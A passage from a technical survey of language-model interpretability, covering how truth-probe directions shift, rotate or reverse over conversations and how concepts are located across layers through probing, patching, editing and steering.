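As described in earlier sections, a rotation moves the best direction, and a shift makes only the cut-off wrong. In a crossing, the direction still works for most questions, but the answers to particular questions have changed sides along it. If half of the test questions concern the conversation, accuracy falls to about 50% in all three cases.

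Comparing the true and false answers to the same question identifies a shift, because the gap between them is still 4. Refitting the direction late in the conversation, on questions unrelated to the conversation, identifies a rotation. The new direction is (0, 1) after a rotation, with a cosine of 0 to the old one, and (1, 0) after a crossing. Scoring the two groups of questions separately then shows the crossing.

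The refit has to include questions unrelated to the conversation, because with only questions about the conversation it would give (−1, 0) after a crossing, as if the whole direction had reversed. If a context reverses the answers to every question, no unrelated questions remain for comparison, and a reversal of the direction is geometrically the same as all the answers changing sides.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report both a shift and a rotation in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to statements in a chat format. At layer 56, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but the scores had a different offset. They conclude that the format changed the offset but not the direction, although a high AUROC is also compatible with some rotation. At layers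 24 to 30, the same probe fell to chance.

Open Character Training, a fine-tuning method that gives a model a particular character, rotated the truth direction. A truth direction trained after the fine-tuning had an average cosine of 0.40 with the original. For historical characters, the new probe gave lower scores to modern facts that people in the character's era rejected, but this change did not show up in the original probe's scores.

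### A factuality direction in Gemma 3

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests whether a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes, without further training of the model. The researchers mainly used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and questions about the topic of each conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They balanced the sets so that "yes" and "no" were the factual answer equally often.

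For each question, they gave the model both possible answers in turn and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. This shows how the model represents an answer whether or not it would have chosen it. They fitted a regularised logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and kept 10% for testing. With $\phi(q,a)$ as the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, $a^+$ as the factual answer and $a^-$ as the other one, the margin score for a set of questions $Q$ is

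$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q}\left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

The subtraction removes any shift common to both answers, so such a shift alone cannot make the margin negative. A shift that affects only "Yes" tokens also cancels in a balanced set. But the margin is a sum, so a few large reversals can outweigh many small correct differences. For example, differences of 1, 1 and −5 give a margin of −3, even though two of the three have the correct sign.

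In the simplest test, an "opposite day" prompt, the user asked the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and two example questions with false answers followed. After the user's instruction and the model's reply, the gap between factual and non-factual answers on the "factuality" direction shrank considerably. After the examples, it reversed, so non-factual answers scored higher. A direction for ethics, computed in the same way, also reversed.

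Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the original direction reflected which answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary prompts this is usually the factual answer, so the data used to fit the direction could not distinguish expected answers from factual ones. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to that data, labelled by what is actually factual. The resulting direction separated facts from falsehoods with or without the opposite-day prompt, and they used it in their later experiments.

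### What the opposite-day training did not prevent

They then replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After both, the margin for generic questions was roughly unchanged, but the margin for questions about the conversation was negative. This pattern is a crossing, because a rotation common to all questions would also have reduced the generic margin.

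The evidence for an unchanged generic direction is somewhat weaker than it looks. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified held-out generic questions after the conversations, which favoured layers with a stable generic margin. They also did not refit the direction late in the conversation, and a direction can rotate a lot and still rank examples correctly. In the consciousness conversation, all scores also shifted somewhat towards "non-factual" alongside the crossing.

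The model's own answers changed along with the scores. The table shows the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

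The label "correct" is debatable for some of the consciousness questions, because it treats denials of experience as factual. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous, and the model got every question wrong in that conversation.

When the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as possible, the result was similar, so the effect does not depend on another model having written the replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Adding one exchange after the chakras conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

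Stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. When the user asked for a science fiction story, the model supplied one about either a civilisation inside the sun or a language model that becomes conscious. The story about the sun changed the scores very little. The story about the conscious model, whose main character had the same name as the model being tested, changed them somewhat more. The effect is therefore larger when the model itself appears to have argued for an idea than when the idea only appears in a story.

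The probe began to detect factuality around layers 24 to 26, and the reversal was present at nearly every layer where it could do so. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4B version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but without any conversation it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, so the main test had no reliable baseline.

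The team also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. Of 100 runs, 70 found a direction that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on the generic questions.

The effect of steering could also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction in an empty context made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely for the chakras questions, but its effect on the consciousness questions stayed much the same. A steering vector tested on short prompts can therefore have the opposite effect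 later in a conversation. Because this test used a different direction and a different token, it does not show whether the factuality direction itself influences answers.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) had more success with a similar remedy. Its lie probe performed best on models playing anti-factual personas when the training data included questions the model was forced to answer with the opposite of the truth. But much of the improvement over an existing truth probe came from reading the token at the end of the turn, which raised the two persona scores from 0.628 and 0.607 to 0.900 and 0.898. Being forced to give the opposite answer may also be more like playing an anti-factual persona than like having a long conversation about chakras.

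### Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant premises

While a conversation changes many things at once, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, changed only one or a few sentences. They measured the probability a probe assigns to a hypothesis being true, first alone and then after a premise that supports or contradicts it. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". Each premise came with a remark that it was correct or incorrect.

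The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on school science questions. Each probe is the mean difference between true and false statements at the layer where the probe was most accurate.

| Premises before the hypothesis | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, described as correct | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Supporting, described as incorrect | 0.54 | 0.52 |
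| None | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting, described as incorrect | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Contradicting, described as correct | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Even the probe trained on isolated hypotheses responded to the premises, and in the right direction. But premises that should make no difference also changed the probabilities. Schouten and colleagues express these errors as multiples of the premise effect, which is the change that the relevant premise causes:

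$$\text{premise effect} = p(h \mid q^+) - p(h), \qquad \text{error} = \frac{|p(h \mid q') - p(h)|}{|\text{premise effect}|}$$

Here $q^+$ is the relevant premise, described as correct, and $q'$ is an unrelated one. The average error was 0.79 for the probe trained without premises and 0.61 for the one trained with them. Replacing the premise with random characters gave errors of 0.68 and 0.51, respectively. So more than half of a probe's typical response to a premise may be unrelated to the premise's content.

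On picture descriptions, a logistic probe trained without premises assigned hypotheses an average probability of 0.50. Supporting premises raised this to 0.67 when the text labelled them correct, and to 0.71 when it labelled them incorrect. A probe that tracked truth in context would not assign a hypothesis a higher probability after its support had been denied.

When a text calls a premise incorrect, a model can sensibly either treat the premise as false or ignore the remark and rely on its own assessment. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B leaned further towards treating the premise as false than the base version did. This could make chat models more likely to accept what earlier turns of a conversation assert, though Schouten and colleagues did not test conversations.

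In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they also moved the activations of premises described as correct towards "false" along the probe's direction. The probabilities of supported hypotheses then fell, by around ten percentage points at most, and those of contradicted hypotheses rose. The position of a premise along the direction therefore affects the position of later sentences. Because the intervention and the measurement used the same direction, the result provides little evidence about the model's written answers.

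### Context as a displacement of concepts

The experiments so far follow one direction through different contexts. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, instead asked how a context moves many concepts at once. If $r(w,\tau)$ is the activation for word $w$ in context $\tau$, and $\tau_0$ is a neutral context, the displacement of the word is

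$$\Delta(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0)$$

The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word. Five other prompts directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, feelings about it, a typical situation or general knowledge. Hu and colleagues measured the displacements of about 1,000 words in base models from six families.

The effect on a concept direction depends on how much the displacements differ from word to word. For two words $u$ and $w$,

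$$r(u,\tau) - r(w,\tau) = r(u,\tau_0) - r(w,\tau_0) + \Delta(u,\tau) - \Delta(w,\tau)$$

If the context moves both words equally, as in a shift, the last two terms cancel and the difference between the words stays the same. If the context moves them differently, that difference can rotate or reverse.

Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates, because the first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in the displacements. But this figure leaves out the average displacement, which principal component analysis normally subtracts first. They also measured the mean squared angle between each displacement and the average direction, which was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians. This corresponds to typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees, at which roughly 40% to 60% of a displacement's squared length lies along the average direction. Context therefore causes a large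 common movement as well as movements specific to each word.

The displacements of individual words follow some patterns. Concrete words were displaced in more uniform directions than abstract ones, with rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation from the average direction. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Hu and colleagues also predicted displacements in one model from those in another. For a held-out word, they found the words with similar displacements in the first model and took a similarity-weighted average of those words' displacements in the second. The predictions were better than chance even after they subtracted the average displacement.

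This suggests that the effect of context on a concept might be predictable enough to correct for. However, the correlations are modest, and the contexts were single short prompts in English. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the displacement builds up over a conversation or whether it explains why a truth probe reverses.

### The invariant-subspace argument

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give a theoretical reason to expect fixed directions. Parts of a transformer read the residual stream by multiplying activations by matrices that are the same in every context. The output layer does this to score possible next words, and each attention head does it to determine what information to copy. Saurez and colleagues argue that any feature read in this way must lie in a subspace that does not depend on context.

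Their theorem applies to features that occur in more than one context and that a linear reader can recover. For a feature $f$, activations $h(c)$ and some function $g$, the second condition is

$$w \cdot h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

If two contexts have the same value of the feature, their activations must have the same dot product with $w$, so the activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Each activation therefore splits into a part that carries the feature's value and a part perpendicular to $w$ that is irrelevant to it. The parts that carry the value span a subspace determined by the feature and the reader, not by any individual context.

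The condition assumes most of the conclusion, since it requires one vector $w$ to read the feature correctly in every context. The conversation experiments call into question whether such a vector exists for truth. The factuality direction in Gemma fails the condition because it scores some false answers above true ones after a conversation. The theorem does not establish whether another direction would satisfy it.

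Fixed weight matrices do not guarantee that a concept has a fixed direction. Different attention heads could read a feature in different contexts, and the multilayer perceptrons can combine several directions nonlinearly. Saurez and colleagues illustrated the second possibility by training a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%.

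Even if an invariant direction for truth exists, a probe may not find it. In the invented example below, the first coordinate encodes truth, the second the answer the instructions ask for, and the third the answer that fits the model's role. Each false answer has the opposite coordinates and therefore the opposite score.

| Context | True answer | Score along (1, 3, 2) | Score along (1, 0, 2) | Score along (1, 0, 0) |
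|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (1, 3, 2) | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Opposite day | (1, −3, 2) | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Role-play conversation | (1, −3, −2) | −12 | −3 | 1 |

The mean difference computed on ordinary questions points along (1, 3, 2), and its readings reverse on opposite day. Averaging the differences from ordinary and opposite-day questions gives (1, 0, 2), which works in both contexts, but its readings still reverse in the role-play conversation. The direction (1, 0, 0) would work in all three. As in the previous section, averaging keeps whatever the training contexts share, which here includes the third coordinate.

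The theorem could also hold for a feature other than truth. A model may need to pass on which answer suits the current speaker, and a fixed direction could carry that information in every context. The direction would then keep its meaning throughout the conversation, but the label "truth" would be wrong.

### Lost meaning or a different standard of truth

A reversed score can be interpreted in two ways. The direction may have lost its meaning because it only ever tracked something that coincided with truth in the fitting data, such as the answer expected of the speaker. Or it may be working correctly and tracking what the model treats as true in that context, much as a reader of a novel can accept that dragons exist in its world.

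The second reading has some support. Schouten and colleagues found that relevant premises move scores the right way and that moving a premise along the direction affects later sentences. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that a rule stated in the prompt can determine whether the model arranges a set of concepts as a cycle or as a branching tree, even when that arrangement conflicts with what the model learned in training, and that the model then uses the arrangement. But context-dependent truth does not explain why unrelated premises and random characters have such large effects.

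*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) supports the first reading. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then kept the probe fixed as the user replied. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649 after the user suggested a wrong answer. The probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true had an AUROC of 0.852 before the suggestion and 0.862 after. The model could therefore still distinguish right answers from wrong ones in a way that the probe missed.

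The probe's score also rose when the model merely repeated a wrong answer, so Tran suggests that the score tracks whichever answer the model sticks with. On questions outside the probe's training data, this result held for Qwen2.5 7B and, after Tran corrected a formatting problem, for Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models.

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is a better explanation than a change in what the model believes, because the scores swing with the speaker in the scripted argument and stories have little effect. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play can leave truth scores almost unchanged. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and scored claims that are false today but that the figure would have accepted, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether for Darwin. Under a system prompt, these claims scored slightly higher than other falsehoods on the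 same topics for all 15 characters, but stayed near the false end of the scale.

The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models, contexts and probe training data. Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations and scored "yes" or "no" as the model's own answer. Sturgeon and colleagues used a persona prompt and mainly scored statements in the user's turn, though their results changed little when they placed the statements in the model's turn. Applying both probes to both kinds of context, in the same model, would show which of these differences matters.

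Sturgeon and colleagues also ran two behavioural tests of whether a model treats a claim as true. They presented a false claim as the model's own statement, then asked either whether it was sure or another question whose answer depends on the claim. After fine-tuning on in-character examples, the model defended the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time and reasoned from them 34.5% of the time. After Open Character Training, the figures were 62.3% and 70.1%. Truth scores rose by 0.05 with fine-tuning on in-character examples and by 0.12 with Open Character Training, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1.

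If claims that had crossed over in Gemma also passed such tests, that would support the view that the model treats them as true, though not conclusively, because a model playing a role can also reason in character. A sharper test would keep the conversation the same and change who makes the claim. If the score measures what the model treats as true, it should be similar whether the model, the user or a quoted stranger says that chakras have power, but it should depend on the speaker if it measures what suits the model's role.

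One could also train a new direction on many conversations, labelled by what is actually true, and test it on new conversations and topics. If it worked there, the activations would still contain the truth in a linearly readable form, and the old direction no longer matched it. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the information might be in a nonlinear form or the training conversations might have been too similar.

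## How a concept is located in particular layers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers computed a direction at one layer, which they fixed in advance or chose because it scored well. These experiments don't by themselves show that the concept is located at that layer, because its location can mean the layers where a probe can read it, the layers where intervening on it changes the output, or the layers that compute it.

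### Three meanings of location

To find where a concept is readable, researchers train a probe at every layer, or calculate how far apart the two classes are, and plot the results by layer. To find where intervening works, they steer or ablate at one layer at a time and record the change in output. Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the concept direction. To find which layers compute the concept, they can use activation patching, which means copying an activation or a layer's output from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the answer changes.

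Different methods can locate the same concept in different layers. Suppose a model has eight layers. Layer 3 adds a sentiment component at the last token of a review, and no later layer removes it. Only layer 6 uses the component, to determine whether the model recommends the product. Probing reads the activation that leaves a layer, and steering and ablation change that activation, while patching replaces what the layer itself adds.

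| Test | Layers where it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Probe for sentiment | 3 to 8 |
| Steering with the sentiment vector | 1 to 5 |
| Directional ablation | 3 to 5 |
| Patching the layer's own output | 3 and 6 |

Steering works at layers 1 and 2, before the model has computed any sentiment, because the added vector stays in the residual stream until layer 6 uses it. Ablation fails there because layer 3 has not yet added the sentiment component. The probe succeeds at layers 7 and 8, even though the component no longer affects anything there. Patching identifies layer 6 as well as layer 3, since layer 6 adds the recommendation. Only the patch at layer 3 also changes the sentiment component in later activations, so checking for that change distinguishes the two layers.

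In a real model, many layers may add to a concept and many may use it, so the boundaries are less sharp.

### The separation score

A layer curve needs a number for each layer. Probe accuracy is one option, but it requires training a classifier at every layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, instead divides the distance between the two class averages by the typical spread within the classes:

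$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+^{(\ell)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-^{(\ell)}\right)}}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the variance within a class, summed over all dimensions. In the invented reviews, the averages are 5 apart and the total variances are 5 for the positive reviews and 4 for the negative ones, so the score is 5/√4.5, or about 2.4. Without the division, a layer could score highly just because its activations are longer.

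This score is called Fisher-normalised separation, after Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis, but Henry points out that it is not Fisher's own criterion. The score divides by the spread in all directions, but only the spread along the direction separating the classes makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose two layers both score 0.5. If the noise at one is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the classes are 0.5 × √4,096 = 32 standard deviations apart along the mean difference, and a cut-off makes practically no errors. If all the noise at the other lies along the mean difference, the classes are only 0.5 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off classifies 60% correctly. The score can therefore peak at a different layer from accuracy.

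Sampling noise also makes the score positive when there is no signal. With $n$ independent examples per class, the score is then about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.09 for 250 examples and 0.32 for 20.

### Four summaries of a layer curve

Suppose a probe on an eight-layer model has the following accuracy above the chance level of 0.5:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
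| Accuracy above chance | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The peak is the layer with the highest value, here layer 5. The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by the height of the curve:

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell}{\sum_\ell s_\ell} = \frac{12.58}{2.32} \approx 5.4$$

The first arrival is the earliest layer that reaches a set share of the peak. At 90%, the curve must reach 0.36, which it first does at layer 4. The plateau width is the number of layers close to the peak. Layers 4 to 7 are within 5% of the peak, so the width is four layers.

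The peak is the least reliable of these summaries. With 200 test items, an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 0.02. The gap between layers 5 and 6 is only 0.01, or two items, so another test set could easily put the peak elsewhere on the plateau. Detecting a true gap of 0.01 at two standard errors would take about 7,500 items per layer if each layer had its own items. If both probes were tested on the same items and disagreed on 5% of them, about 2,000 items would be enough.

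Plateaus are common because later layers inherit what the residual stream already contains, so the curve mainly shows where the concept first becomes readable, not where the model uses it. A plateau also pulls the centre of gravity towards later layers. In a model with 32 layers, a concept that becomes readable at layer 5 and stays equally readable has its centre at 18.5, which is 13.5 layers after it first appeared. If it became readable ten layers later, the centre would move by only five.

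### The expected layer in BERT

Layer summaries of this kind go back to work on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) examined which of BERT's 24 layers contain the information needed for eight linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech or working out which noun a pronoun refers to.

They used two measurements. For the first, they trained a probe on a weighted sum of all layers and let it learn the weights, then calculated the weights' centre of gravity. For the other, they trained a series of probes, each of which could use one more layer than the last. The improvement from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta_\ell$, and the expected layer is

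$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

For the curve above, this measure gives a much earlier location than the centre of gravity. If a probe that reads all layers up to the current one improves by 0.10 at layer 2, 0.20 at layer 3, 0.08 at layer 4 and 0.02 at layer 5, and not at all after that, the expected layer is 1.22/0.40, or about 3. The later layers on the plateau don't affect the result because they add nothing new.

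Both measures used by Tenney and colleagues put the tasks in the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline: parts of speech came first, then phrase structure and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally what pronouns refer to. But the measures placed many tasks in different layers, with most of the improvement coming in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that probes can get many easy examples right from shallow cues in early layers, while harder ones need later layers.

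Syntactic information was also more localised than semantic information. For some semantic tasks, the weights were close to uniform and accuracy kept improving up to the highest layers, so a single layer number would have described them poorly. The order also holds only on average. In one sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and labelled it as an organisation only after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

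*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that the weights come entirely from the training data, so they do not show which layers matter for new examples. Tenney and colleagues themselves caution that observing a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often test a probe at every layer and report the accuracy at the best one. If they use the same test items to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy, the result is too high, because the best layer's score is partly due to chance.

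Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.90 and the errors at different layers are independent. With 200 test items, the highest of the 32 measured accuracies will average about 0.94. If the activations contain no information about the concept, the highest will average about 0.57, which looks significant if it is tested as though only one layer had been measured. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations and their errors are correlated, so the highest measured accuracy overstates the true accuracy by less.

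Choosing the layer on separate examples, as Said and colleagues did, removes this bias but does not make the choice reliable. The layer they chose for Yoruba sentiment varied widely depending on how topics were allocated. Researchers making claims about the layer itself should therefore repeat the selection on resampled data and report the range of layers selected.

### Concept allocation zones

Reporting only the best layer also hides the shape of the separation curve, which can have several peaks. Henry divides each curve into "concept allocation zones". Henry is an independent researcher, and withdrew several of the preprint's original claims in its second version, from August 2026.

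The method finds local peaks in the curve and divides the layers into zones at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. Every layer belongs to a zone, so a zone can span the whole model. For the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone covers all 48 layers. Each zone gets a score that rises with its width, the height of its peak above the surrounding dips, and how strongly the activations at the peak vary along one main axis.

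Henry applied the method to seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, in 35 models, with 250 contrast pairs per concept, and found an average of 2.20 zones per concept in each model. A curve can have several peaks if different layers pick up different cues, such as individual words in early layers and the meaning of the sentence in later ones. Henry tested one version of this explanation by checking whether the direction at the earlier peak was more similar to the vectors of related words, but found no difference between early and late peaks.

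Some of the peaks may also be too small to matter. Henry's detector counts a peak if it rises above the neighbouring dip by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and merges two zones if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of the maximum. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the first threshold from 10% to 0.5% raised the total number of zones across the seven concepts from 7 to 10.

The number of zones can depend on a few answers. In the invented accuracy curve, three more correct answers out of 200 at layer 7 would raise its accuracy from 0.38 to 0.395 and create a second peak, 0.005 above the dip at layer 6. This difference is 1.25% of the maximum, so the peak passes the 0.5% threshold, but the 3% rule merges the two zones. With a merging threshold of 1%, the concept would have two zones.

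The results also depend on the dataset, which Henry rebuilt between the two versions of the preprint. The average number of zones fell from 3.4 to 2.20, and the main peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45.

The choice of main zone also affects comparisons between models. Henry predicted that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models, and the first version reported a median rank correlation of 0.47 with the average order. The second version reports 0.05 when the main zone is the one with the highest score and 0.43 when it is the one with the tallest peak. Henry treats 0.05 as the primary result and counts the prediction as not supported. None of the framework's seven predictions was confirmed.

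The causal evidence for the zones is limited. Removing (ablating) the concept direction at a zone's peak usually reduced the separation between the classes, even in low-scoring zones, but Henry notes that this test is partly circular because the separation score measures the same difference that the ablation removes. A zone's score also did not predict how much ablation reduced the separation. In a small test on the models' next-word predictions, ablation at a peak had no more effect than ablation at matched control layers.

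In a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tests whether the peak is the best layer to take a direction from. Henry compares the peak with the first layer after the zone, reasoning that the direction is still changing at the peak. The later layer did better in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. Against control layers at a similar depth, however, it did better in only 263, which is consistent with chance. The improvement therefore came from using a deeper layer, not from the zone boundary.

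### Causal tracing and editing

Locating something in a model does not necessarily show where to change it. The most influential evidence for this comes from research on facts rather than concept directions. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, and then used the results to decide which layer's weights to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit and found that it does not do so reliably.

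Causal tracing starts by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original output of a few neighbouring layers at one token and measures how much of the lost probability returns. If this raised the probability to 0.50, the tracing effect of those layers would be 0.499/0.922, or 54%.

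Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, by restoring the multilayer perceptrons of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME, which edits the weights of one layer, to make the model give a false answer. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in that answer's probability that the edit achieved. If tracing showed where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its tracing effect is large.

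At layer 6, ROME's default for the model studied, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Editing methods work well in layers 4 to 9, and they could change many facts that appeared to be stored outside those layers.

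The correlation may be weak partly because ROME's success rate varied too little between layers for tracing to predict much. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But these high rates also support Hase and colleagues' main point, because when an edit works at almost every layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

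The invented eight-layer model suggests why. Steering worked at any layer before the one that used the sentiment component, including layers that had nothing to do with computing it. An edit can likewise add information that a layer did not carry before, as long as a later layer uses it.

Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks designed to be more like tracing. In the task most like tracing, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

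### Reading layers and steering layers

Later work has also found layers where a probe can detect a concept but steering has no effect, and several studies have looked for measurements that predict where an intervention will succeed. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied tasks with a one-token answer, such as "2 + 5 =", in Gemma 2 2B. A logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. The probe's accuracy may partly reflect unequal class sizes. The steering target for sequences, "November", was the answer to only 10 of 433 prompts, so a probe separating these from the rest could reach 98% accuracy by never predicting the target.

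As an alternative, Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. Billa measured how often the correct answer ranked first. This rate was zero for all five tasks in layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The table compares the layer chosen with the logit lens with the best layer found by steering at each of the 26 layers in turn.

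| Task | Best steering layer | Recommended layer | Share of the best effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 | 99.7% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% |

The recommendation worked for four of the five tasks. But all the best layers were between 22 and 24, so the experiment gives little evidence that the method can distinguish tasks that need very different layers. Some steering vectors were also based on very few examples, with three prompts for the analogy target and four for the word transformation target. The common rule of choosing the middle layer can also fail. When Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris", steering at layer 22 changed the answer, but steering at layer 13 had no effect.

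The best layer for adding a vector depends on what the vector represents and which token receives it, so late layers are not always better. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models questions such as which month comes four months after March. Adding vectors that represented the month in the question at that month's token changed the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Adding vectors that represented the predicted answer at the last token changed it in roughly the last third. This pattern would arise if the models read the month from the question fairly early and work with the answer at the last token from then on, so that changing the month after that point is too late to affect the answer. Billa's vectors also represented answers, which fits their success in late layers.

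The strength of the intervention also matters. Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length has less effect in later layers. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 40 by 14 degrees, but one of length 200 by only 3 degrees. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate directions. At a layer 92% of the way through the smaller of its two models, steering almost completely failed, which the paper attributes to the length of the activations. At a layer 86% of the way through the larger one, 46% of the features did not reach the target effect at any strength tested. When a sweep uses the same coefficient at every layer, a layer can therefore seem unsuitable for steering only because the intervention there was too weak.

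In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched over layer and steering coefficient together. They studied 20 concepts, such as apathy or a tendency to bring up cooking, in three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they combined 5 pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. A language model judged the steered answers for coherence and the presence of the concept.

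To predict which layers would work, they measured how well the differences agreed with one another at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. If $\hat v_i$ is one of the $N$ differences, scaled to length one, the alignment at layer $\ell$ is the average cosine over all pairs of differences:

$$\mathcal{A}(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat v_i^{(\ell)} \cdot \hat v_j^{(\ell)}$$

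The steering vectors came from activations averaged over the model's answers, because vectors made this way steered better. Layers with high alignment were more likely to be good for steering, and these layers differed between concepts.

Robertson and colleagues then limited an automatic search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment. The average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result in a run fell from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best result changed by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale. The restriction is useful, but it does not pinpoint a layer, since 15 layers are more than half of the total in the smallest model. It also clearly reduced steering quality for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. This happened mainly when alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment during the answer followed different patterns across the layers.

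Alignment also did not explain why some concepts remained hard to steer even in the restricted search. Robertson and colleagues divided the agreement between differences from the same question by the overall agreement. A high ratio means the direction is consistent within a question but varies between questions. Concepts with higher ratios tended to need more trials (correlation 0.44) and reach lower scores (correlation −0.46), so changing the layer only partly solves the difficulty of steering.

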